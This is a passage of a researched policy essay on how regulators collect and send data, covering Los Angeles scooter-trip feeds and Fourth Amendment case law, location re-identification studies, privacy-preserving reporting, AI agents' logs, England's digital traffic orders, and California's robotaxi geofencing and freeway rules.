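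The city can rely less than before on the fact that its data contains no names. Google's first two batches of data had no names either, and the majority treated police access to location data as a search, without suggesting that the search began only with the three names. Gorsuch wrote explicitly that it began at the first step. Still, the police had a warrant that led from a track to a name, and the data followed the same phone for two hours. LADOT's feed never requires the operator to name a rider, and a new record starts when the next person unlocks the scooter. Gorsuch's property theory would probably not help riders much, because it relied on Google's agreement, which called the location history the user's information and let the user edit or delete it. A company's log of its own scooter is harder to describe as the rider's information.

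The difference between police and a permitting agency matters most once a court has found a search and asks whether it was reasonable. Kagan wrote that officers looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. LADOT was managing pavements, so even if a court now found a search, the city could still rely on Judge Gee's second reason. But that reason has also weakened, because it rested partly on the rider's choice to be tracked and on how little a single trip reveals.

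Los Angeles would probably still win, though it might have to show that its data collection is reasonable. That would be a change for regulators, because a city doesn't have to justify collecting data under the Fourth Amendment unless the collection is a search. If it is, a judge can ask why the city needs the exact route, why it needs it within five seconds, and who else can see it.

### The company's own privacy

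The third-party doctrine applies to riders because they are claiming privacy in someone else's records. It doesn't apply to a company that objects to handing over its own records, so Jump's lawsuit might have gone differently from Sanchez's if Jump hadn't abandoned it.

*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) shows how. New York wanted to find illegal short-term lets, so it passed a law requiring rental platforms to report every month on their hosts and listings in the city, including names, addresses and payments. Airbnb and another platform, HomeAway, sued before the law took effect. Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in these records, which they kept confidential to keep them from competitors and maintain customers' trust. The law demanded records on every listing, whether or not the city suspected a problem. Engelmayer thought the law was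 probably unconstitutional and temporarily blocked it. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020, with a narrower reporting duty.

In April 2026 another judge of the same court, Colleen McMahon, reached the opposite result for chauffeured cars. New York requires car services to report the time, driver and location of their trips, and McMahon rejected a challenge by the car service Wheely and two affiliates, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). The main difference was that she found New York's car services to be a "closely regulated" industry, because the city regulates almost everything they do. Courts allow warrantless inspections more readily in such industries, where owners can expect officials to look at their records. She also held that companies could get precompliance review by challenging the rules in state court before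 they faced any penalty.

Wheely appealed, and the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Wheely. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It also argues that precompliance review means little when a rule demands every record for ever, because a judge has no particular request to narrow. Judge Gee, by contrast, considers uniform collection less worrying because officials can't pick their targets. Both concerns are reasonable, since uniform collection prevents favouritism but also gives the government records about everyone.

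The purpose of the data also matters. New York says it needs trip records to enforce limits on driver fatigue and protect passengers, according to Spear's. S.T.O.P., a privacy group, answers in *Wheely USA, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026) that precise coordinates aren't necessary to tell whether a driver is tired. The objection is strong because the city could calculate working hours from times alone. Los Angeles has a better case for collecting the locations of parked scooters, because it regulates where they are parked.

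### Demanding an AI agent's log

An AI agent's log could reveal much more than a scooter's. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hospital appointment. The agent finds the referral in the user's email, checks the calendar for a free morning and pays a deposit. If the agent's operator keeps a full log, that log will contain part of the referral, a calendar entry and a record of the card payment.

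Under *Chatrie*, the user has a good argument for protecting the first two. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The payment looks more like the bank records in *Miller*, which the Court did not overrule. Alito wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall under the third-party doctrine, although he doubted that the distinction would last. A regulator that demanded whole logs would therefore collect protected and unprotected material together. Asking for only a few fields, such as the time and type of each action, would be legally safer.

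The operator could object separately, as Airbnb did. AI agents are not on the Supreme Court's list of closely regulated industries, and most operate without a permit. A legislature could create a licence and make data sharing a condition of it, as Los Angeles did. But McMahon relied on a dense set of existing rules, which general-purpose agents don't yet face, and a new licence alone would not create that history of regulation.

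These cases also treat a standing report differently from a query. A rule that every operator must send the same few fields each day resembles the uniform collection that Judge Gee approved. A query about one operator, or one user's agent, is closer to the officer's request for a hotel register in *Patel*, so the operator would probably need a chance to object before answering. A compliance interface that requires an answer within seconds leaves no time to object. It would have to let the operator refuse, give a reason and send the dispute to a judge without paying a penalty in the meantime.

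Company employees can also be a useful check on data requests. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Software that answered every correctly formatted request would have handed over the data on all 19 users.

Regulators would also have to control what happens to the data after they collect it. The Ninth Circuit's approval of MDS did not extend to sharing the data with police, and an agency that passed AI agents' logs to investigators would lose much of the benefit of calling its search administrative. The "administrative" label alone offers little protection. Just Security describes a Philadelphia man who emailed a federal prosecutor in support of someone's asylum claim. Hours later, Google told him that the Department of Homeland Security had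 used an administrative subpoena to demand two months of records about his online sessions.

Companies can also stop holding data on their servers. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants of the kind used in *Chatrie*. If operators did the same with agents' logs, a regulator connected to their servers would have no logs to read. A legislature could require operators to keep a copy, but the operators could challenge that requirement with the arguments Airbnb used in New York.

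## How much a regulator needs to see

The trip records that Los Angeles collects don't name riders, but someone who knows a little about a rider can sometimes pick out that rider's trips. A regulator can lower this risk by collecting fewer details, or by collecting them later or less precisely. Each of these changes also limits which rules the regulator can enforce.

### Finding one rider in a file without names

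Suppose Ana lives in one of six houses at the end of a quiet street in Los Angeles and rides a scooter to work at a dental clinic. Riders in the city took about 28,000 trips a day in the first permit year, so a month of weekdays produces roughly 600,000 records. Someone who knows where Ana lives and works searches for trips that began within 50 metres of her house between 7 and 9 a.m. and finds 24. Of those, 17 ended within 50 metres of the clinic, and all 17 are Ana's if nobody else in the six houses works there.

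The file may then reveal that every Thursday, just after the clinic closes, a scooter goes from its door to a hall where an addiction support group meets, and that an hour later another goes from the hall to Ana's street. Privacy researchers use the term "re-identification" for this matching of nameless records with outside information. The matching would probably fail if Ana lived in a tower of 300 flats and worked at a large hospital.

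In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of location data for 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour. Two points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out more than half of the people, and four were enough for 95%. Clary, Griffin and colleagues cite both figures in *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* (2021), which supported Sanchez's appeal against Los Angeles.

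Critics replied that people would be harder to single out in a bigger dataset. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of phone records from a million people, and four points singled out 98% of them. For 60 million people, their model put the share at 93%, although they could prove only that it was at least 22%. They also tested El Emam's method. Starting from 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true share was about 70%. This is strong evidence against El Emam's estimate, although it isn't an independent replication, because de Montjoye worked on both studies.

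A unique record doesn't identify a person until someone matches it with other information. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test of seven published attacks, the best of which re-identified only 20% of people. That is far below 95%, though the same researchers later designed better attacks.

Estimates of how many people can be singled out by their home and work locations also vary widely. A study of US census data, summarised in *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, found that the pair singled out 5% of people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* gives a figure of up to 35% for phone users' two most visited masts. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, found 68% among 100,000 people in Japan, using squares about half a kilometre wide. Adding one more regular destination raised that to 91%. Smaller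 areas and smaller samples both make people easier to single out, which probably explains much of the variation.

The Japanese dataset's publisher had hidden the city and the dates. Mishra and colleagues compared the density of the traces with population maps of ten cities and found a near-perfect match with Nagoya. They also found five weekday holidays in the activity patterns, including a rare Tuesday holiday for the emperor's enthronement, which dated the first day to 15 September 2019. A Saturday with a sudden drop in activity was the day a typhoon struck.

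MDS data are in one respect harder to exploit than phone data, because they include no code for the rider, whereas a phone dataset gives each person the same code for months. Clary and colleagues' 95% figure assumes that the dataset already groups each person's points together, so they go too far in arguing that the starts and ends of two trips make four points and therefore identify a rider 95% of the time. With MDS, someone first has to work out which trips belong to the same rider, which is easy for Ana because she has a routine, but not for a tourist who rides only twice.

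Even data about parked scooters can reveal trips. In *On the Data Fight Between Cities and Mobility Providers*, Baltra, Imana and colleagues (2020) collected the public feeds that four companies used to show customers available scooters. They inferred a trip when a scooter disappeared from one place and reappeared in another, and they checked the method by finding their own rides in the results. They also found a cluster of eight trips beside a marijuana dispensary, where one scooter arrived and left five minutes later. For ethical reasons, they did not look up where that rider had come from.

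### Five objections to bulk collection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told California's legislature in *Legislation is Needed to Set Clear Limits on Local Authorities’ Access* (2019) that the worst mistake would be to collect data first and decide what to do with it later. EFF did not object to data about scooters between rides, which it thought were enough to check whether companies served poorer areas. The *Coalition Letter to DDOT re Dockless Mobility Data* (2020) complained that Washington, D.C.'s transport department had not clearly explained how it would use trip data or when it would delete them. The objection to collecting data without a clear plan for using them has some merit in Los Angeles, which demanded live reports before it had a system that could respond to them.

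Keeping trip data for longer makes people easier to re-identify, because repeated commutes are easier to recognise than a single one. EFF complained that Los Angeles had no detailed limit on how long it kept the data. In its published replies to comments, LADOT (2019) said it was following the city's general guidelines and considering a more specific policy.

Police access was another concern. LADOT promised to release raw trips only under a court order, subpoena or other legal process, but EFF wanted a warrant, which requires a judge to find good reason for the search. LADOT answered that police could already get the same data from the operators. That is true of a single request, but a city database puts every company's trips in one place. In September 2022 the council went further than LADOT's promise and voted to bar the department from disclosing MDS data to law enforcement, according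 to California Insider's *LA Council Bans Sharing of Mobility Service Data With Law Enforcement* (2022). Others have sought such data too. Clary and colleagues recount that personal injury lawyers in Chicago subpoenaed the city's scooter database to investigate a hit-and-run.

A second copy of the data also gives thieves and dishonest employees another place to find it. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* (2020) warns that stolen or leaked trips could help an abuser find a victim. Something similar has happened with road tolls. A man in Illinois subpoenaed his former wife's toll records and used them to track her despite a restraining order. When EFF asked about LADOT's plans for a data breach, the department described the city's security rules and a new cyber lab, but did not say what it would tell riders after a breach.

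The last objection is that people may avoid lawful trips if they think the government is watching. EFF's *Tell the City Council to put the brakes on LADOT’s rider surveillance* mentions trips to medical appointments and prayer. This effect is plausible, but neither side presented measurements of it for scooters. The city's high ridership doesn't disprove it, because many riders may not have known about the data feed, and ridership totals don't include trips people decided not to take.

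### Why cities wanted the records anyway

LADOT replied that it needed the data to check whether companies were obeying their permits. By April 2019 it had used MDS to monitor fleet sizes, the handling of complaints and the distribution of scooters in poorer neighbourhoods. If operators sent only totals, the city would have to trust that they were correct. Its inspectors caught the company that misreported the status of many of its scooters only because they could compare the record for each scooter with what they found on the street. That is a good argument for collecting the status and location of parked scooters, but a weaker one for collecting riders' routes.

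City officials also wanted trip data for planning. *'This is creepy': In LA, scooters become the next data privacy fight* quotes a group of chief data officers who called raw data "essential for internal urban planning" but proposed grouping trips by block to protect riders. In its *Privacy Guide for Cities* (2020), the Open Mobility Foundation accepts that cities should treat MDS data as sensitive personal data. It advises them to start with a specific use, collect only what that use requires and delete each part as early as possible. Enforcement usually requires detailed recent records, while planning requires totals over a longer period.

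Los Angeles adopted its own data protection principles in April 2019. They classified raw trip data as confidential, which exempted it from public records requests, and barred contractors from selling it or using it for other purposes (LADOT, 2019). LADOT also promised to publish a list of the data it collected and, after the pilot, a report on outside requests. It turned down the Brentwood Neighborhood Council's request for a way to track tickets for riding on the pavement, saying that this went beyond the minimum data it needed.

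These are promises about how the city will behave once it has the data. In the Sanchez case, Judge Gee declined to rely on them because the two sides disputed whether the city was keeping them. A system that never receives a route doesn't depend on such promises.

### Ways to send less

The simplest change is **delay**, where the operator sends the same records a day or a month later, as Uber offered to do and as Los Angeles allows for routes. The city then can't clear a crowded bay the same morning. Delay stops a stalker from following someone in real time, but Ana's commute is as easy to find in last month's file as in today's.

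With **coarser location**, the operator sends an area instead of a precise point. For public releases, Louisville rounded coordinates to about a block, Austin used census tracts and Minneapolis used street segments. By 2021 MDS was testing a similar feature for regulators, in which an operator reports only that a scooter has entered or left a region the city has drawn. If that region is a drop zone, the city can still enforce its cap but can't tell where in the zone a scooter stands. *There goes Wally* (2018), a study of phone data from a whole country, found that making places and times less exact reduced re-identification but wasn't enough alone to guarantee anonymity.

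**Aggregation** replaces individual records with totals, such as 40 trips from one neighbourhood to another between 8 and 9 a.m. In *Los Angeles Residents’ Location Privacy at Stake in Ninth Circuit Case* (McBrien, 2022), the privacy group EPIC proposes leaving trip records with the operator or a third party, which would answer the city's questions with totals. Ride Report, a company that works with more than 70 cities, already turns scooter data into totals for them. The city can't recalculate a total without the underlying records, so it needs a right to audit the company that holds them. Small totals can also reveal what one person did, as when the only trip counted from Ana's street to the clinic is Ana's. The usual remedy is to withhold any total below a minimum, such as ten.

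An operator could also report only breaches. Its software would compare each scooter with the rules and send a record whenever a scooter broke one. Ordinary speed cameras that photograph only speeding cars work much like this, but the police control those cameras. If the operator does the checking, an absence of reports could mean that every scooter complied, that the connection failed or that the operator stopped checking. A regular message confirming that the software is running would rule out only the failed connection.

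With **on-device checking**, the scooter itself compares its speed with the limit. It sends the city "complied" or "exceeded", plus a digital signature made with a secret key stored in its hardware. The city uses a matching public key to confirm that this scooter sent the message and that nobody has altered it, but the signature can't show that the speed sensor works. Lorries in the European Union have a similar system. Their tachographs record driving time and speed, and newer models send officers at the roadside a short list of warning signs, such as a sensor fault. The officers use this list to decide which lorries to stop, and must delete it within three hours unless it suggests tampering or misuse.

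**Differential privacy** adds random noise, so that a result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A version for locations makes nearby places hard to tell apart. If *x* and *y* are two places a distance *d* apart, then for any report the system might send:

*P(report from x) ≤ e^(εd) × P(report from y)*

A smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. Baltra and colleagues added noise to the locations of parked Bird scooters, with *ε* set so that the two probabilities differed by at most a factor of six for places 250 metres apart. The noise put 115 scooters, or 3%, outside Los Angeles, a few of them possibly in the ocean, and each neighbourhood lost four on average. That might be acceptable for enforcing a limit on the whole fleet, but not for checking whether a scooter is in a parking bay, because noise at this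 setting shifts each location by roughly 280 metres on average.

The method also works less well for repeated trips. If a system adds fresh noise every time someone goes home, the errors tend to cancel out, and the average location is close to the house. When Mishra and colleagues added noise on a scale of one kilometre to the Japanese traces, they could still identify Nagoya. Across the methods they tested, settings strong enough to protect people ruined the data for analysis.

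**Cryptographic proof** could in principle give the city an exact answer without the underlying data. Every minute, the operator would send a short code computed from all its scooters' positions. The code reveals nothing about the positions, but the operator can't later change them without producing a different code. The operator would also send a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement about the coded positions is true without revealing the data behind it. The statement might be that no bay holds more than five scooters. Some cryptocurrencies use such proofs to confirm payments while hiding the amounts, but no city is known to use them for scooters. The proof can't show that the operator coded the true positions. An inspector who finds a scooter in the street could ask the operator to reveal that scooter's position and check it against the code, so the city would need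 to see only a few records.

### Four rules and the data they need

| Rule | Least data for routine checks | What the city has to check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | Number of vehicles in service, by area if the cap varies | Whether the operator left any out |
| Speed limit | Signed confirmation that the vehicle has the current map, and an alert if it exceeds the limit | Whether the sensor and motor control work, using test rides |
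| Parking ban | An alert when a vehicle parks inside a large banned area; a photo and vehicle number for a strip of pavement | The exact position |
| Equity requirement | Number of available vehicles in each neighbourhood every few hours | Whether those vehicles are present and usable |

Checking these rules doesn't require knowing a scooter's route. Baltra and colleagues estimated the size of each company's fleet by counting parked scooters when almost none were in use, and used a snapshot from 2:54 a.m. to map Bird's fleet across the city. They concluded that Los Angeles could have done both with the existing public feeds. They did not study parking rules. Inspectors would also still have had to check the feeds, because the companies supplied them.

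Trip data would not help much with parking either, because satellite positioning is too imprecise to distinguish a scooter at the kerb from one in the middle of the pavement. A resident's photo can show the difference without revealing who rode the scooter there.

A city needs to know about routes to plan a bike lane, but it can use the number of trips on each street. Investigations are harder, because if an operator's totals look wrong, the city may need the individual records behind them. Even then, it could ask for one company's records for one afternoon instead of a permanent feed of everyone's trips.

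### What an AI agent's log gives away

Suppose the law requires an AI agent to get its user's approval before it spends more than $200. A user asks an agent to reorder three months of antidepressants, and it messages the user's sister about who will collect the package and pays $240. A full log would contain the prescription, the message and the address. To check the rule, a regulator needs to know only that the payment exceeded $200 and that the user approved it first. The operator's software could send those two facts with a signature, without sharing the rest of the log.

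Removing the user's name from the full log would do little to hide who the user is. A scooter record needs outside information to identify someone, but a message may contain that information itself, such as a sister's name and the date of an operation. Even a list of the tools an agent used can be revealing, since a request to a fertility clinic's booking system reveals about as much as a scooter trip to the clinic. Recording "booking" and leaving out the clinic would be the equivalent of recording a scooter's location less precisely.

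The four scooter rules have rough equivalents for agents. Once the law had defined what one agent is, a regulator could enforce a cap on an operator's agents with just a count of them. To enforce a limit on how fast agents place orders, it would need only an alert when an agent exceeded the limit. For a ban on buying certain goods, which is like a parking ban, the operator could report only attempts to buy those goods. Equity is harder to check. To find out whether an agent that screens job applicants rejects one ethnic group more often, someone has to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the log may not otherwise contain. The regulator could receive totals for each group, but the operator or an auditor would have to collect additional sensitive data to calculate them.

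Existing designs differ in where they keep the detailed record. The EU's AI Act leaves the logs of high-risk systems with companies. Deployers will have to keep them for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An authority that wants a provider's logs will have to give reasons. With the kind of file *Policy Cards* proposes, a regulator could request only the two facts about the $240 payment and exclude the prescription. With access to the searchable log in *Think Before You Act*, it could look for unapproved payments without reading the other entries, but the interface would have to limit its searches, because unrestricted search would expose nearly as much as a copy of the log.

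Rules about what an agent says are the hardest to check privately. The two facts about the payment don't show whether the agent described the purchase honestly when it asked for approval. Someone would have to read the request, or have another AI model read it and report the result. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular model had labelled the message "not misleading", but not that the label was right. An auditor would therefore still need to read some messages, preferably a small sample from users who had agreed to it.

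## Publishing road rules and sending orders to driverless cars

The privacy problems with scooter records and agents' logs arise because data flows towards the regulator. Two systems now in operation send information mostly in the other direction, and neither requires identifying the people in the car. In England, councils publish traffic restrictions as data that a car's software can read. In California, police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can order a robotaxi company to keep its cars away from an emergency.

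### An English traffic order as data

Councils use traffic regulation orders, legal documents that are usually on paper, to lower speed limits, restrict parking or make streets one-way. UK government guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes a central store for digital versions of these orders.

Suppose a council closes Mill Lane to motor traffic while children arrive at the primary school. Its lawyers write an order that names the street, the hours and the exemptions, and the council formally makes the order. Council staff or a software contractor then mark the closed section on a digital map and enter the restrictions. The software puts them into a standard format and sends the record to the central service. In simplified form, it might look like this:

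```
order:        Mill Lane (School Street) Order 2026
restriction:  no motor vehicles
place:        Mill Lane, Church Road to Station Road
shape:        [list of map coordinates]
days:         Monday to Friday, school term
hours:        08:15 to 09:15
exempt:       emergency vehicles, residents with permits
starts:       7 September 2026
```

A navigation company registers once with the service, and its software can then request the record through an API for free. A car planning a trip for half past eight will take another route. The record is machine-readable but not machine-executable, so the company's software still has to determine whether today is during term time and whether the car has a permit.

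Information in this system goes only from the council to the companies. The council doesn't learn whether a particular car stayed out of Mill Lane, and it can't use the record to give an order to one company. Los Angeles could suspend a scooter operator that ignored its published caps, but an English council has no such power over a company that reads its data.

### When the order and the data differ

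The guidance says that the digital version is an extract from the order and has no legal force. If the order closes Mill Lane until 09:15 but someone types 09:00 in the digital version, a driverless car that enters at 09:10 breaks the order, even though the official data showed the street as open. If the mistake is 09:30 instead, cars take a longer route for 15 minutes and nobody breaks the law. The first mistake is worse for the car's operator, which can't detect it from the data alone. An operator that relies on the digital version in good faith has no automatic protection, as is also the case with official coded versions of statutes.

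An exemption that the extract leaves out causes a similar problem. So does a record that nobody updates when the roadworks finish early.

The sign at the end of the street is a third version of the rule. A driverless car can read the sign with its cameras and compare it with the data. A cautiously designed car would obey whichever was stricter and report the difference to the council. A fleet that passed thousands of signs a day would probably find mistakes faster than the council's staff.

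As long as councils can choose whether to publish their rules, a street with no record in the central service may have no restrictions, or its council may not have sent them in. Software can't tell which, so it can't treat the service as a complete list of the rules.

Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in force since May 2026, lets the transport secretary make regulations requiring authorities to supply information about their traffic restrictions. No such regulations appear to be in force in early December 2026, so publication is not yet compulsory. Ministers will have to decide whether the duty covers only new orders or also those that councils already hold on paper. If it covers only new orders, a street with no published record could still have a restriction from 1987. The regulations would also be a good place to set a deadline for correcting mistakes.

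### California's two-minute order

A fire crew at a burst gas main has no time to write the kind of order an English council writes for a planned closure. California's legislature addressed such emergencies in Assembly Bill 1777, which it passed in 2024. The bill's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

The law, as published by FindLaw, lets an "emergency response official" issue an "emergency geofencing message" to the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle. "Manufacturer" includes companies that fit self-driving technology to cars made by others, so it covers robotaxi operators such as Alphabet's Waymo. The officials include dispatchers, police officers and other first responders, and the list is open-ended. An emergency must be sudden and unexpected and require immediate action, so a planned street festival doesn't qualify.

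The message must identify a place, direct vehicles to leave or avoid it, and give the restriction's initial duration. The official bases that duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and can extend it later. A street address or junction is enough to identify the place, and the official can use any "commonly available communication methods", so an ordinary email would probably do. The order is binding, but California does not require it to be machine-readable. Whether software or an employee reads it depends on the channel each company sets up.

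Once an official notifies a company that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to start. The law sets no common format, so a dispatcher in a city with three robotaxi companies may have to learn three procedures. The set-up period also lets a company find out whose messages it should accept, since a forged message could remove all of the company's cars from a district.

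Suppose a builder hits a gas main in San Francisco at 2 p.m., and a dispatcher immediately tells the company to keep its cars two blocks away for 90 minutes. The company has until 2:02 to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It might do this by changing the map its cars use to plan routes, so that cars outside the area reject trips into it and cars inside plan routes out. Three of the four cars inside leave by 2:05, but the fourth is stuck behind a fire engine until 2:20. The company has still met its legal duty, which was to issue the direction within two minutes.

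The dispatcher may not know about the fourth car. The law doesn't require the company to acknowledge the message or to report when the last car has left, so the dispatcher would have to telephone to find out. For one badly placed car, a telephone call is probably more useful than a geofence, because the company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds and the person who answers must be able to stop the car or move it as the official directs. Each car must also have a voice link that reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds.

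The section sets no fine for a company that misses the two-minute deadline. A company can't renew or expand its permit without certifying that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, the voice link and the override controls, but that condition doesn't mention geofencing. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, added geofencing to the list for driverless testing permits in its new rules, the *Order to Adopt*. The main penalty for ignoring a two-minute order is therefore a permit decision, which takes much longer than the time the company has to comply.

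### From "prohibited" to "issue direction"

The DMV first proposed a stricter rule. The draft regulations that the California DMV (2025) published in April defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless cars could not operate at all until the agency that sent the message let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV agreed and explained that it had rewritten the definition to match the law.

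The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), described the finished rule in stronger terms than the rule itself uses.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Adopted rule, April 2026 | Announcement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the order requires | No driverless cars operating in the area | Company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Same two-minute duty, but cars inside "must exit" and no others may enter |
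| When it ends | When the agency allows cars back | When the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it | When the incident ends |

Under the draft, the car behind the fire engine would have been in violation for 20 minutes with no way to leave. A company can control what it tells its cars but not the traffic around them, so the objection was reasonable in practice as well as in law. But the adopted wording also helps a company with a weaker excuse. If a car enters the area from outside because of a software fault after the company has sent its direction, the company can argue that it did everything the rule requires. The announcement describes such an entry as a violation that could lead to permit restrictions or suspension, but a press release can't add a duty to the regulation.

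In the draft, the area stayed closed until someone reopened it. Now it reopens automatically at 3:30, so if the gas leak takes three hours, somebody at the scene has to remember to extend the order before then.

### Monthly files and the companies' other objections

California has tried to send orders quickly but collects most of its data slowly. The new rules require companies to report miles driven, collisions, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and system failures. Companies fill in standard .csv templates (plain-text tables) and upload them through the California DMV's website. A dictionary for each template defines its fields, formats and units. The DMV says regular reports will arrive monthly or quarterly. In Los Angeles, by contrast, scooter data arrived within seconds, while orders went out by email.

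Companies persuaded the DMV to drop the disengagement report, which had to list every time a test driver switched off the self-driving system, even as a precaution. They argued that routine takeovers were a poor measure of safety, which is fair, since the old count penalised companies for having cautious test drivers. Under the new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This requires a judgement that the old rule didn't. If a driver grabs the wheel half a second before the car might have braked by itself, someone at the company has to decide whether the system had malfunctioned.

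The DMV also dropped a requirement to explain the causes of every hard-braking event, because people would have had to review each one by hand. Braking for a child and braking for a plastic bag can now produce much the same row in the table. To tell them apart, the department can use a separate power to demand details about particular incidents, called a "request for information". This follows the pattern of routine reports and targeted queries, but people write and answer the queries.

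Several other changes favored the companies. Remote assistants, who advise a car without driving it, no longer need individual permits, though remote drivers do. Companies also don't have to submit an updated safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, within ten business days of each important change. They had said it was unclear which changes were important.

The California DMV didn't make every change commenters wanted. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, it rejected a complaint that its definition of a safety case was broader than the industry's. It also kept heavy driverless trucks off most local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a "direct route" between places such as depots and distribution centres, though it no longer requires companies to submit a list of every such route. The DMV defines a direct route as one that is "generally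 linear or geographically logical", which a truck's route planner can't check as simply as a speed limit.

### A ticket without a driver

When a robotaxi makes an illegal turn, police have no driver to ticket. Since July, they have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice must give at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate, and it applies only when the self-driving technology was engaged.

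The DMV's announcement presents the notices as a way for police to cite companies and mentions no fine. The notices may be most useful as evidence, because the department can compare what an officer who saw the turn wrote with the monthly files the company writes. They can't be used to measure how often robotaxis break traffic law, because an officer has to see a violation to write a notice.

### Emergencies since July

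No official appears to have used a geofencing message yet. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, an unsigned commentary written about three weeks after the law took effect, says that nobody had sent one, and no public report of one appears to have followed by early December. The lack of messages in the first three weeks proves little, because a company given notice on 1 July would have had until about the middle of August to complete the set-up.

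After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July, about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge for hours, and tow trucks removed some whose batteries had died. The commentary argues that this showed the two-minute rule can't work, but it wrongly says that the law gives cars two minutes to clear the area. Waymo could have complied with a message that night even if none of the cars had moved. The commentary is right that an order can't free a boxed-in car. It also points out that each car receives its directions over the mobile network, which a large crowd can overload.

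An order to stay away, sent before the roads filled up, would have worked better than an order to leave. But a fireworks show is a planned event, so the city might have had no emergency to declare until the streets had jammed. A published closure like the one for Mill Lane suits a planned event better than an emergency order does.

Five days later, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders. KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that the agency wanted changes by the end of the month. According to Live in the Future, the letter described cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, smoke and traffic cones, but it included no penalty or standard for an acceptable solution. A warning letter applies to every company in the country and requires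 no new equipment, but the companies decide how to respond.

Most of the failures in the letter were failures to recognise a scene, which a geofence can help prevent. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July because an empty one had driven into an active fire scene without detecting the heavy smoke. A car that can't detect smoke can still avoid a street that is marked as off limits on its map. But someone has to send the message before the car arrives, and fire crews have little time in the first few minutes. A dispatch system that already records the address of each fire could send the message automatically. That would be a compliance interface in the full sense, which AB 1777 allows but does not require.

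Later in July, Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

California added a conventional penalty in October. Moon (2026) reports in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* that companies will face penalties when a vehicle obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) identifies the law as Senate Bill 1246 and gives the maximum penalty as $10,000. The law also requires companies to give their vehicles stronger operator support from 2028.

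The new penalty depends on where the car is, and a company can't avoid it just by showing that it sent a direction. This fills part of the gap in the geofencing rule, but a robotaxi could still block an ambulance for 29 minutes without reaching the time limit. The penalty will do more to make companies send someone to move a stranded car than to clear a street while the crew still needs it.

### The freeway ban

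California's most forceful action of 2026 was to bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, which it did without using an interface. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

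The department said that the cars posed an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits to finish an investigation before acting. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and there had been no collision, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. This reply is incomplete because the department's power to act on imminent hazards is meant to prevent injuries.

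The order came six days after the Burlingame incident, much later than a geofencing message is meant to arrive. But it had far more effect, as Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. A geofencing message expires after a set time, while the California restriction lasts until Waymo satisfies the department with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

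But permit powers had already failed once. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which came after Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed service later in the year. The department could order the company to fix the problem but had no quick way to confirm that the fix worked, and it learned that the fix had failed when three more cars drove into a work zone.

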